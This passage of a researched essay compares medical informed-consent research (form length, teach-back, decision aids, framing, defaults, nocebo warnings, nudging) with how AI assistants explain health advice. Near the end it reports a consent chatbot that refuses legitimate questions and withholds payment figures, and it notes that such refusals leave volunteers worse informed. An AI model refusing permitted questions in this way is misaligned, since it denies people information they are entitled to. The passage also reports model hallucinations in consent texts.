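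The share who hold this view depends on how researchers ask. In the Mexican cancer study, 29% said they had signed to free the hospital and doctors of responsibility, and none chose the option that consent was meant to protect their own rights. In a survey of surgical patients, 59.5% believed that consent forms protect the doctor from being sued, but 82% thought the forms were necessary. People can evidently regard the form as protection for the hospital without objecting to it.

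Ranking studies found similar results. *Egyptian patients’/guardians’ experiences and perception about clinical informed consent and its purpose* reports a survey in which 1,092 people ranked possible purposes of consent as they saw current practice. At all three kinds of institution studied, protection against litigation had an average rank between 4.7 and 5.0, close to the 4.4 to 5.0 for informing the patient. In *Patients’ perceived purpose of clinical informed consent*, Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (2014) surveyed 488 adults in Saudi Arabia about what consent was for in practice and what it should be for. Respondents preferred a model based on individual autonomy, in which consent enables patients to decide for themselves.

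A minority of patients already see the consent form as a sign that they can refuse surgery. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview studies, quotes one patient who felt she had a choice only when she was given the form, though lawyers may have designed it to protect the hospital. Another patient remembered having the form "shoved under my nose" before going down to surgery.

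### What users know about AI assistants

Surveys of AI users more often measure familiarity than knowledge. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half of the adults used chatbots, 96% said they knew at least a little about AI, and about one in five were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot. These answers are self-reports, like a patient's statement that she feels well informed.

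The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research tested knowledge of AI in a poll of 2,301 American adults in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyzed their data. Although 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, only 28% correctly answered that chatbots do this by guessing what words should come next from patterns they have learned. Another 45% thought that the system looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Random guessing among the four options would have produced 25% correct answers. Regular users did no better than others, at 27%.

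Users may not need to know about word prediction any more than patients need to know pharmacology. The idea that assistants look things up is also partly right, since many now search the web. But if the woman thinks that "2.5 percentage points" came straight from a medical database, she will see little reason to check it, even though the system may have made the number up.

In the same survey, 51% of respondents correctly answered that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up. Of the rest, 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. AI users were correct 49% of the time and non-users 52%, a difference well within the margin of error. But someone may know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the jargon for it, so the share who understand the danger is probably higher than 51%.

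It is harder to establish whether people know how often assistants are wrong, because the error rate depends on the model and the kind of question and changes with each new release. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults about how often, how and why they verify chatbot answers. These habits don't show whether people know the error rate, since a person who checks every answer may still not know whether one in five or one in 500 is false. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), 49% of users thought the models they used were smarter than they were. They may well be right on many subjects, but a model that is smarter than its user can still make mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug.

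### What users know about their data

Users' understanding of how companies use their data is easier to assess, because the answers can be checked against the companies' policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six leading developers' policies, found that all six use people's chats to train their models. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used such assistants at least once a week. Of these, 35.8% knew that companies could use their data for training, 53.8% did not know, and 10.5% believed that companies did not do this. Asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure.

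Even here, the correct answer has changed over time. Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to train on chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. A person who used only Anthropic's assistant in 2024 and believed the company was not training on her chats could have been right, though the sample probably included few such people, since 92.7% used ChatGPT. A user who learned a company's policy may therefore be wrong about it a year later because it has changed.

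DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults found that 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or police can demand chat records, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats. DuckDuckGo benefits from alarming results because it promotes its own chat service as a private alternative. But the survey may understate how many people were unaware, because it asked them whether they knew these facts, and some may have said yes to avoid looking ignorant. Its result on training is also close to the British one, although the American sample included people who never use AI.

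People who know that a setting exists may still misunderstand what it does. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier research in which many participants had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and about the effects of deleting their data. It concludes that such misunderstandings limit people's ability to give informed consent. The woman with the heart tablet may have told the assistant about her joints, her weight and her father's death, so the use of her data is also material to her. Surveys suggest that she is more likely than not to be unaware of that use.

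### Tests of AI explanations

No study appears to have measured users' understanding of AI explanations as carefully as medical researchers have measured patients' understanding of what they consent to. The surveys of AI users cover general knowledge about the technology and do not test what people understand after reading an assistant's actual answer.

Some related research relies on participants' ratings of their own understanding. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants read one of several kinds of reasoning text and rated how well it helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations scored better than the raw text from DeepSeek-R1. The paper describes this as an improvement in comprehension, but good ratings may not reflect actual understanding, since the Argentine trial participants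 also gave themselves good ratings.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) came closest to a graded test in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving school math problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the next step. If the step's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four options, in 50 questions.

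In one example, a model working on a problem about a man called James who runs 60-meter sprints writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without the earlier sentence, the model went on to something else. Most readers would assume that the statement about the sprints depended on the sentence in which the model first restates the distance.

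Participants scored 29% on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Those who took more time or used AI more often did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Here too, confidence was a poor guide to understanding, as how well participants expected to do was not significantly related to their scores.

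A consent questionnaire tests whether people understand what a document says, while Levy and colleagues asked about causes that the text does not state. The results therefore do not show that people understand AI explanations less than half as well as trial participants understand risks. A person could fail the second test and still follow the math perfectly. Users of the leading commercial assistants also do not normally see raw reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that reading a trace does not reveal how a model used it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the woman would understand advice about her tablet.

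To find that out, researchers could show people the advice and ask them to say in their own words how many of 40 people who take the tablet avoid a heart attack because of it, what harm it may do and what else they could try. They could ask once with the answer still on the screen and again a month later. They could also ask whether the explanation describes how the system reached its advice, as Kim and colleagues did in interviews with ChatGPT users. Every participant in a drug trial signs the same form, but an assistant may word its answer differently each time, so researchers would have to fix the answers in advance or mark each person's understanding against the answer she received.

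## Trials of shorter forms, better conversations and consent software

Many proposals for better consent begin by shortening the form, because extra information can leave people understanding less, a problem called disclosure overload. The UK Supreme Court had a similar worry when it told doctors not to bombard patients with technical detail. Researchers have run trials of shorter forms, longer conversations, videos and, most recently, language models.

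### Long forms and disclosure overload

In 1969, Epstein and Lasagna asked 66 people, nearly all of them women who worked at a hospital or medical school, whether they would take two tablets of "acetylhydroxybenzoate" or a placebo for their next headache. Some read a short description of the drug and its dangers, and others read longer ones. The longer the form, the less people understood and the fewer volunteered. Among those who got the longer form, two volunteered although they had conditions that made the drug unsafe for them, and five missed the warning that it could kill.

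When the researchers revealed that the drug was aspirin, 20 of the 21 people who had refused it said they would go on taking aspirin. Epstein and Lasagna concluded that information should be brief and to the point. But the refusals do not prove that the forms had confused people. Once they knew the drug's name, they could rely on years of taking it without harm, which was better evidence than anything in the forms. The missed warnings are stronger evidence of overload, though they involve only a handful of people.

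Consent forms kept growing. In one comparison, their average length nearly doubled between 1975 and 1982, and Australian researchers found that the median rose from seven pages to 11 between 2000 and 2005. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) report that forms for COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words. A typical adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need about 34 minutes to finish one. The average research form requires 11th-grade reading skills, while 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame sponsors and review boards that worry too much about legal protection.

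### Trials of shorter forms

The largest test of a shorter form took place inside a real trial about when people with HIV should start treatment. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 clinics in 21 countries to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. Afterwards, 4,229 participants answered questions about what they had agreed to.

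The share of participants who knew that chance would decide when their treatment started was 82.0% with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form was ahead by 0.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 5.2), so any real difference is probably small. The median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. Fewer people thought the concise form was too long (10.7%, against 19.2% for the standard form), but those who received it were no more satisfied with the consent process overall.

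Smaller studies had similar results. Stunkel, Benson and McLellan gave 138 research volunteers either a standard Pfizer form or a concise one, and average comprehension was about the same in both groups. Krishnamurti and Argo asked patients what they wanted to know about a trial and built new forms around the answers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, these forms were 86% shorter and people with severe asthma understood them equally well.

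Removing 4,000 words, two-thirds of Grady's standard form, made no difference to understanding that the researchers could measure. This is evidence against a simple version of the overload story, in which extra words reduce understanding, and equally against the fear that short forms leave people uninformed.

But two features of Grady's trial may have hidden a benefit of the concise form. It was still at a ninth-grade reading level, only about one grade below the standard form. Staff also explained the study in person, which usually took an hour or more at nearly half the clinics, so participants may have learned more from these conversations than from either form.

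Emanuel and colleagues tested consent forms without an accompanying conversation. They asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial and gave each one of three forms to read online. One was a long form from a real trial. The other two had simpler words, shorter sentences, tables and a timeline of visits. Participants could not look back at the form while answering questions.

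| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| School grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score on 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form scored higher overall than the other two, and the short form did not do significantly better than the long one. Plain writing and good layout therefore seem to matter more than length, although the trial cannot separate their effects. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) also found that 192 adults in Georgia did significantly better on a test of a plain-language document. The short form in the 2026 trial was as plain as the medium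 one, so it may have lost explanations that readers needed. But the participants in that trial were healthy and had no real decision to make, and a talk with staff might have erased the differences.

Almost everyone in all three groups felt well informed, even though fewer than a third of those who read the long form knew the most common risk.

Shortening a consent form can do harm if it removes the numbers. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle and Gillies, 2020) describes an experiment in which 96 people read about the side effects of a new skin drug. Half saw only words such as "common", and the rest also saw the European Union's figures for those words, such as 1–10% for "common". People who saw only the words estimated the chance of side effects to be about three times as high as the others did, and were less willing to join the trial. Coyle and Gillies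 found only seven studies on how to present risk in trial consent and no clearly best method, though frequencies such as "one in 40" looked promising.

Sending the form early may also help. In Grady's trial, 86.0% of participants understood randomization at clinics that always mailed the form before the visit, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. The researchers did not assign clinics to mail forms, so better organization at those clinics may explain the difference. But mailing the form costs little and gives people time to think of questions.

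### Teach-back and longer conversations

In teach-back, a doctor explains the treatment, asks the patient to restate the main points in her own words, and corrects anything she has misunderstood. This tests the explanation as much as the patient's understanding, since a doctor who hears the same mistake from several patients can change what he says.

Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 52 trials of ways to improve consent to surgery and other procedures. They counted how often each type produced a statistically significant improvement over standard consent:

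- Conversations with teach-back, or with a test followed by feedback, improved comprehension in 3 of 3 cases.
- Interactive computer, tablet and phone programs did so in 11 of 13.
- Videos, pictures, models and recordings did so in 15 of 27.
- Written materials did so in 6 of 14.

In two of the three trials in the top group, patients explained key facts back to the doctor. In the third, patients took a test and received a corrected copy, and a nurse then phoned to go over what they had not understood. The extra time in the three trials averaged 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes. Some computer programs also tested users and gave them feedback. All eight interactive methods with a check of understanding worked, counting these programs and one anatomical model that patients handled during the discussion. Of the 43 methods that were not interactive, 23 worked.

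The number of successful trials does not show how much patients learned, and the trials were too different for Glaser and colleagues to calculate an average effect. Individual results varied widely. English patients with broken limbs scored 64% with a two-page leaflet and 41% without it. A pamphlet made no difference for Canadian thyroid patients, who scored 80% with it and 83% without. Among people having cataract surgery, an information sheet at a second-grade reading level raised the average score from 7.7 to 10.8 out of 12. The average with an eighth-grade version was 9.1, which was not a significant improvement.

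Teach-back's perfect record comes from very few trials. In the full set of 52 trials, none had a low risk of bias and 44% had a high risk. Patients who have just rehearsed the answers may also do better on a similar test without being better able to use the information. Even so, teach-back added an average of only two or three minutes in two of the three trials, and interactive methods still did better in the studies with a lower risk of bias.

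One comparison in the review helps explain why shorter forms have had disappointing results. Written materials improved comprehension in 6 of 10 cases when patients got them on top of standard consent, but in none of the 4 cases where they replaced part of it. For videos and other audiovisual aids, the figures were 11 of 17 and 1 of 4. The numbers are small, but people seem to benefit more from another chance to learn the information than from being given less of it.

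Glaser's team updated an earlier review, *Interventions to improve patient comprehension in informed consent* (2011), which covered 44 studies. Most of the methods in that review helped, but none was clearly better than the rest. Grady and colleagues cite reviews of research consent that had already found extended discussions to be among the most promising approaches.

Both reviews found that researchers mostly test whether patients know the risks. In the later one, 44 of the 52 studies measured knowledge of risks, but only 18 measured knowledge of benefits and 16 of alternatives. Glaser and colleagues take this as a sign that preventing malpractice claims still matters more than patients' autonomy. That may be right, since patients who sue over consent usually complain about an undisclosed risk. But the review left out decision aids for choosing between treatments, and studies of those are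 the most likely to test knowledge of alternatives.

### Decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the reasonable options, including no treatment where appropriate, and the likely results of each. Many also help the patient work out what matters most to her. She usually receives a consent form after someone has recommended a treatment, but a decision aid is for use while she is still choosing.

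The evidence for decision aids is much stronger than the evidence for any consent form. The 2024 Cochrane review of decision aids covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on a 0 to 100 knowledge scale than people who received usual care. They were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks and benefits, and about 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their values. Using the aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half on average, while using it beforehand made no clear difference to the consultation's length.

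Usual care sometimes includes very little information, so some of the gain may come from giving people any clear account of their options. Still, these trials measured whether the choice suited the person who made it, which most consent studies do not. A decision aid would show the woman considering the heart tablet her chance of a heart attack under each option.

### Videos and interactive programs

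Software can give everyone the same explanation of a procedure at any hour. *Digital tools in the informed consent process*, a review of 73 studies, found that videos improved understanding in 13 of 18 studies of consent to treatment but in only 2 of 7 studies of consent to research. Interactive programs improved it in 10 of 12 treatment studies and 8 of 14 research studies. Videos may add less to research consent because it is normally longer and more closely regulated.

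A large recent trial supports the doubts about video. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, randomly gave 1,535 people either 11 pages of text or the same text with a 13.5-minute video. The video had three versions, one presented by a doctor, one by an actor playing a patient, and one animated. Among those who agreed to join the study, 87.3% of the text-only group got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% of the video groups. The videos did not significantly change the share who joined either. Scores were already high, which left little room for improvement, and people who declined to join were not tested.

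People can also score well on factual questions with a weak grasp of what the facts mean. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly whether they had watched a video or read a form. About 35% of each group correctly answered the one question that required them to draw a conclusion.

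Interactive consent forms do not always improve understanding. *Participants Retained Information Best From Highlighted Informed Consent Form* describes a study in which people with asthma were each given one of five versions of a consent form. Those who saw the most important information at the top were the most likely to answer questions correctly. A version that let readers jump to whichever sections they liked was among the worst. The successful programs in Glaser's review often did more than let users choose what to read, and asked them questions about what they had learned.

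### Language models that rewrite consent forms

Language models can easily produce simpler text. GPT-4 cut the median reading level of 15 American medical centers' consent forms from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. The formulas for these grades mostly count syllables and words per sentence, so a form that wrongly listed a risk as 25% instead of 2.5% would get about the same grade.

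In a Korean study of liver surgery, editing by a language model shortened the sentences and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. Attempts to simplify text that is already simple can also fail. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which traditional leaflets on pain drugs required a grade 8.3 reading level and GPT-3.5's versions required grade 10.2.

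*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* drew on the records of 70 patients who had received targeted drugs at a Beijing hospital in 2025. The researchers had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, write consent information for each patient and compared it with what the doctors had written. Three specialists, who did not know which texts were which, gave the model's texts a median quality score of 60 and the doctors' texts 50. The model's texts were better on risks, benefits and alternatives, but 27.1% of them contained hallucinations (invented information), compared with none of the doctors' texts. The researchers found no significant difference in omissions or other inaccuracies.

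Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on who checks the text. If a doctor reviews the fuller draft and removes the invented statements, the result could be better for patients than either text. But patients who get the draft directly cannot tell which sentences to ignore.

Almost none of this research shows that patients understand more. According to the surgical review, none of the plastic, oral and general surgery studies it discusses found better patient comprehension. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes another project, in which GPT-4 summarized consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said they understood the trial better afterwards, but people also felt well informed after reading Emanuel's long form. The GPT-4 project also found errors where the model went beyond the original text.

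### Chatbots that answer patients' questions

Only a few randomized trials have let patients talk to a chatbot before giving consent. Dababneh and colleagues describe a Turkish trial in which patients facing coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, asked GPT-3 their questions. These patients understood the risks significantly better than patients whose doctors had obtained consent in the usual way, but were no more satisfied.

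In a Canadian trial, men planning a vasectomy either talked to GPT-4 before their appointment or had only the normal consultation. The doctors rated the first group's understanding at 8.8 and the second's at 6.7. The first group's appointments were also shorter, at 7.7 minutes compared with 10.6, but this excludes their time with the chatbot. The ratings are weak evidence, because doctors may overestimate what patients understand and the trial could not fully hide who had used the chatbot.

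In a Chinese pilot trial, *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious and understood their arthritis better after using ChatGPT. Patients also need to know what the operation could do to them, and lower anxiety is not a benefit if they are calmer because the chatbot played down the dangers.

Other studies have graded the answers without involving patients. Surgeons assessed ChatGPT's replies to 139 questions about spinal surgery, found serious medical errors in 1.3% of the replies, and judged 31% too general. In a separate test on orthopedic questions, GPT-4 gave 27 references, 37% of which did not exist.

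For *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (2025), Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues asked four chatbots for everything a patient would need to know before consenting to each of six cancer operations. Three surgeons scored the answers on a scale from 16 to 80. Gemini averaged 72.3, Grok 63.0, ChatGPT 48.0 and DeepSeek 47.1. Without the three items about sources, Grok would have scored slightly higher than Gemini. But Grok's answer about removal of the esophagus mentioned a "rectal feeding tube" after the operation, which surgeons do not use for this purpose.

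These models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The chatbots also lectured, which may be a more lasting problem. In 23 of the 24 answers, they neither checked what the patient had understood nor invited questions. The researchers' prompt encouraged this by asking for all the information at once, but an anxious patient might well do the same.

Developers can restrict a chatbot to approved material, but this makes it somewhat less useful. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a chatbot that looks up passages in a study's approved consent documents before it answers, and tries to turn away questions it should not handle, such as whether the person ought to join. It correctly refused 97 of 100 unsuitable questions, compared with 90 for GPT-4 working directly from the consent document. But it answered only about 25 of 36 legitimate questions,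 while GPT-4 answered all 36. It also avoided giving exact figures for what participants would earn. Payment is a material fact for a volunteer who asks about it, so a refusal that protects the institution can still leave her worse informed. No actual research participants have tried the system.

### What an AI assistant could use, and what it would cost in time

An assistant could give its answer in layers. The woman asking about the heart tablet might first read that one person in 40 avoids a heart attack over ten years, that some people get muscle pain, and that exercise, other drugs and no treatment are also options. A 60-word answer would take her about 15 seconds to read, and a 600-word answer would take two and a half minutes. Similarly, American rules have required consent forms for federally supported research to begin with a short account of the key information since January 2019,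 according to *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms*. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that people who used an early consent chatbot liked being able to control the pace and depth.

The danger is that most people will read only the top layer. Emanuel and colleagues note that when a standard form comes with a short summary, participants routinely ignore the form. So everything material, including the muscle pain, has to be in the first few sentences and not behind a link marked "more".

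An assistant could also ask questions before it advises. The woman could answer "Do you already have muscle or joint pain?" in a few seconds, and her answer could change which facts matter to her. No trial described here isolates the effect of such questions. The reasons to ask them are that interactive methods have generally succeeded and that an assistant cannot tailor advice to facts it does not have. Each extra question delays the advice, and many users would probably give up after five or six.

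Checking people's understanding is the best-supported method, but it takes the most time. The assistant could ask the woman how many of every 40 people the tablet helps. If she said ten, it could correct her before she decided. *AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025) describes using GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions that test people's understanding of cancer trials, though the answer to an open question would be harder to guess.

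Two and a half minutes of teach-back per patient would add 50 minutes to the day of a surgeon who sees 20 patients. With an AI assistant, only the user's time is limited. If she asks ten questions a day, a check of that length after each answer would take her about 150 hours a year. It makes more sense to check her understanding only when a mistake could be serious or hard to undo, such as when she is about to start or stop a drug, and to let her skip the check.

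Teach-back also depends on the teacher being right. If the assistant had invented the figure of one in 40, a successful check would only reinforce the woman's false belief, so the assistant needs to verify the figure against a reliable source before asking her to repeat it.

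## Experiments on framing, defaults and disclosed persuasion

An assistant can check every figure it gives and still push the woman toward one decision by its choice of words. Psychologists call this framing, and the best-known medical experiment on it dates from 1982.

### Survival rates and death rates

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery, which kills some patients at once but saves more in the long run, and radiation. One group read how many patients die:

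- Of 100 people having surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 will have died by one year and 66 by five years.
- Of 100 people having radiation, none die during treatment, 23 will have died by one year and 78 by five years.

Another group read how many patients out of 100 survive, which for surgery is 90, 68 and 34. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of the people who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. The physicians shifted in the same direction as the patients. McNeil attributed the shift to the step from 0 deaths to 10 feeling larger than the step from 100 survivors to 90. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 framing experiments, found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64).

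Macchi and Zulato suspect that much of McNeil's result comes from an arithmetic mistake by readers. The 32 surgery patients who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment, but a reader may count them as 32 more. A reader who adds up the three numbers for each treatment gets 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients, so surgery appears worse even in the long run. The survival figures do not encourage this mistake.

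They first repeated the original experiment with 150 Italian students, a third of whom studied medicine and another third statistics. Of those who read about survival, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who read about deaths. Some students complained that the death figures added up to more than 100. In a second experiment, half of the 180 students read the original wording, and the gap was again large (64.4% and 22.2%). The other half read either the survival figures or death figures reworded to say "22 more will have died by one year". In that half, 73.3% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 71.1% after reading the death figures.

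A third experiment, with 430 people, used only death figures. Of those who read the original wording, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who read the clearer wording. About half of those who read the original wording said its numbers were wrong, while 11.4% of those who read the clearer wording did.

This is good evidence that misreading produced a large part of the effect, but not that it produced all of it. The two groups that read the clearer wording in the second experiment had only 45 students each, too few to rule out a real gap as large as the 17 points in the 1982 study. The distinction matters for consent because a clearer sentence lets people who misread the numbers choose what they wanted all along. It is hard to say which choice is really theirs if they understand both versions and still choose differently.

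Framing may also matter less in a real consultation. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant link between the framing and the choice. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in framing to compare.

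### Three true accounts of the heart tablet

The assistant could describe the benefit of the woman's tablet in any of these ways:

| What the assistant could write | Decision it favors |
|---|---|
| "It cuts your risk of a heart attack by 25%." | Taking the tablet |
| "One person in 40 who takes it for ten years avoids a heart attack." | Less clear, since 39 people gain nothing |
| "Over ten years, it gives people an average of about six extra weeks before a heart attack." | Declining the tablet |

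The six weeks follow from the same figures. If the benefit grows steadily from zero to 2.5 percentage points over the ten years, it averages 1.25 points, and 1.25% of ten years is about six and a half weeks.

The order in the table rests on two sets of findings. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) concludes that people see a relative reduction as larger than an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat, and are more likely to be persuaded by it. *One intervention, many ways to explain risks* (I.M. Matters, 2008) describes a Norwegian study of 1,754 people by the physician Peder Halvorsen. Some read that a drug prevented a heart attack in one of every 13 patients. Others read that it postponed heart attacks, either by two months for everyone or by eight months for one patient in four. Those told that the drug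 prevented heart attacks were the most willing to take it, although Halvorsen had wondered whether people would prefer a guaranteed benefit.

Doctors have the same choice of wording when they describe real drugs. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives the example of Scottish men with high cholesterol, half of whom took a statin for five years. Among the untreated men, 7.9% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 5.5% of the treated men. A doctor could truthfully call this a 30% reduction, a reduction of 2.4 percentage points, or a benefit for about one man in 42.

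The most persuasive wording is not necessarily the best one. Akl and colleagues warn that it is uncertain whether relative reductions help people choose in line with their own values. Carling and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of six ways to describe the benefit of statins, comparing people's choices with the values they had expressed. The results favored natural frequencies, which are simple counts of people. The woman would be told, "Of 40 people like you, four will have a heart attack without the tablet and three will have one with it." This sentence includes her starting risk, which all three statements in the table leave out.

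### Choices already marked on the form

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested defaults in patients' real advance directives, which are their instructions for future care. The 132 patients had incurable lung diseases or cancers of the chest. Some received a form with an X already beside care aimed at comfort, some received one with the X beside care aimed at extending life, and the rest received an unmarked form. All could choose any option, and the nurse showed them how to cross out an X they did not want.

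Of the patients who returned a form, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when there was no default and 43% when the default was to extend life. The forms also affected decisions about particular treatments. For example, 54% of the group with the comfort default refused a feeding tube, compared with 26% of the group with the life-extending default.

Afterwards, a researcher phoned the patients, explained the default, read their choices back to them and offered to let them change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form, so nobody changed a choice about care. Satisfaction was high in all three groups.

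Halpern and colleagues think that patients may have developed their preferences while filling in the form, rather than starting with settled ones. That would explain why so few changed their minds, but so would the paperwork, since a new directive needed two witnesses or a notary. Some patients may also have grown attached to a choice they had discussed with their families. The phone call therefore shows that the patients could live with their choices, but not that the default hadn't steered them.

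*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (Halpern, Small and colleagues, 2020) repeated the main result in a larger trial. Among the seriously ill patients who returned a form, 63.5% chose comfort when it was the default, 49.5% when there was no default and 37.5% when the default was to extend life. But the researchers found no differences between the groups in quality of life, hospital admissions or place of death over a median of 18 months. Only 264 of the 492 patients returned a valid form, which may be one reason. Another may be that doctors and families decide much of a dying patient's care without following the form closely.

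### Warnings that produce side effects

Disclosure can also change how a treatment feels, because a patient who expects a side effect is more likely to have it. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect.

*Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007) describes a trial of 120 sexually active men with enlarged prostates, who all took finasteride for a year without knowing its name. The doctors warned only half the men that the drug might cause erectile dysfunction, loss of libido and ejaculation problems, but that these were uncommon. Among the 107 who completed the trial, 43.6% of the warned men reported at least one sexual side effect, compared with 15.3% of the others. For erectile dysfunction alone, the figures were 30.9% and 9.6%.

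The warning may have caused some of these problems, or it may have led men to notice and report problems they would have had anyway. Questionnaire answers cannot show which happened. In either case, a man might give up a useful drug because of a symptom it did not cause. But the unwarned men lost the chance to refuse the drug over a risk that many of them would have cared about.

The nocebo effect is well established but varies a lot. *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 130 experiments that found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 experiments with patients and found mixed results. In a Swiss acupuncture trial, patients who received an intense briefing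 reported 1.31 times as many side effects, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.82, so there may have been no effect. In a Turkish study of psychiatric drugs, uninformed patients reported more side effects and stopped treatment more often. That study did not assign patients at random, but it is a reason to doubt that not informing patients always spares them discomfort.

Church and colleagues also cite controlled trials suggesting that the nocebo effect may cause up to 78% of the muscle symptoms that people report on statins. If the woman's tablet works like a statin, a warning about muscle pain could cause her more pain than the drug does. The assistant would have a kinder reason for withholding the warning than the obstetrician in *Montgomery*, who wanted to prevent a choice she disagreed with. But the woman would still be unable to weigh the muscle pain in her decision.

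The assistant could give a better answer by adding, if the trials of her drug support this, that most people never get the pain and that people on dummy tablets often report it too. *Value of the Run-In Period* describes another option, "contextualized informed consent", in which patients learn about the nocebo effect and then choose whether to hear about minor side effects. O'Neill would probably approve, since she wants patients to control how much they hear. But someone other than the patient has to decide which side effects are minor.

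It is also unclear how much teaching people about the nocebo effect helps. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* discusses a 2025 review of 21 controlled studies whose results varied widely. In one study, people with headaches who had learned about the effect blamed fewer symptoms on an inert tablet two minutes after taking it, but not four days later.

### Whether nudging is compatible with consent

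A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably shifts decisions without removing options or changing incentives much. The X on Halpern's form is one example. In their book *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges partly by arguing that nobody can present a choice without influencing it. A form has to list some option first, and a doctor has to say either "90 survive" or "10 die", or say both in some order. If every presentation pushes people one way or another, they conclude, it may as well push them toward what is good for them.

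The philosopher Shlomo Cohen applied this idea to medicine in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013). Cohen accepts that some nudges improperly exploit weaknesses in people's thinking, but defends many others as a way to both respect a patient's freedom and look after her health. *Ethics of default options for advance directives*, an article for clinicians, suggests, for example, that doctors can choose words that encourage families to forgo resuscitation when its burdens outweigh its benefits.

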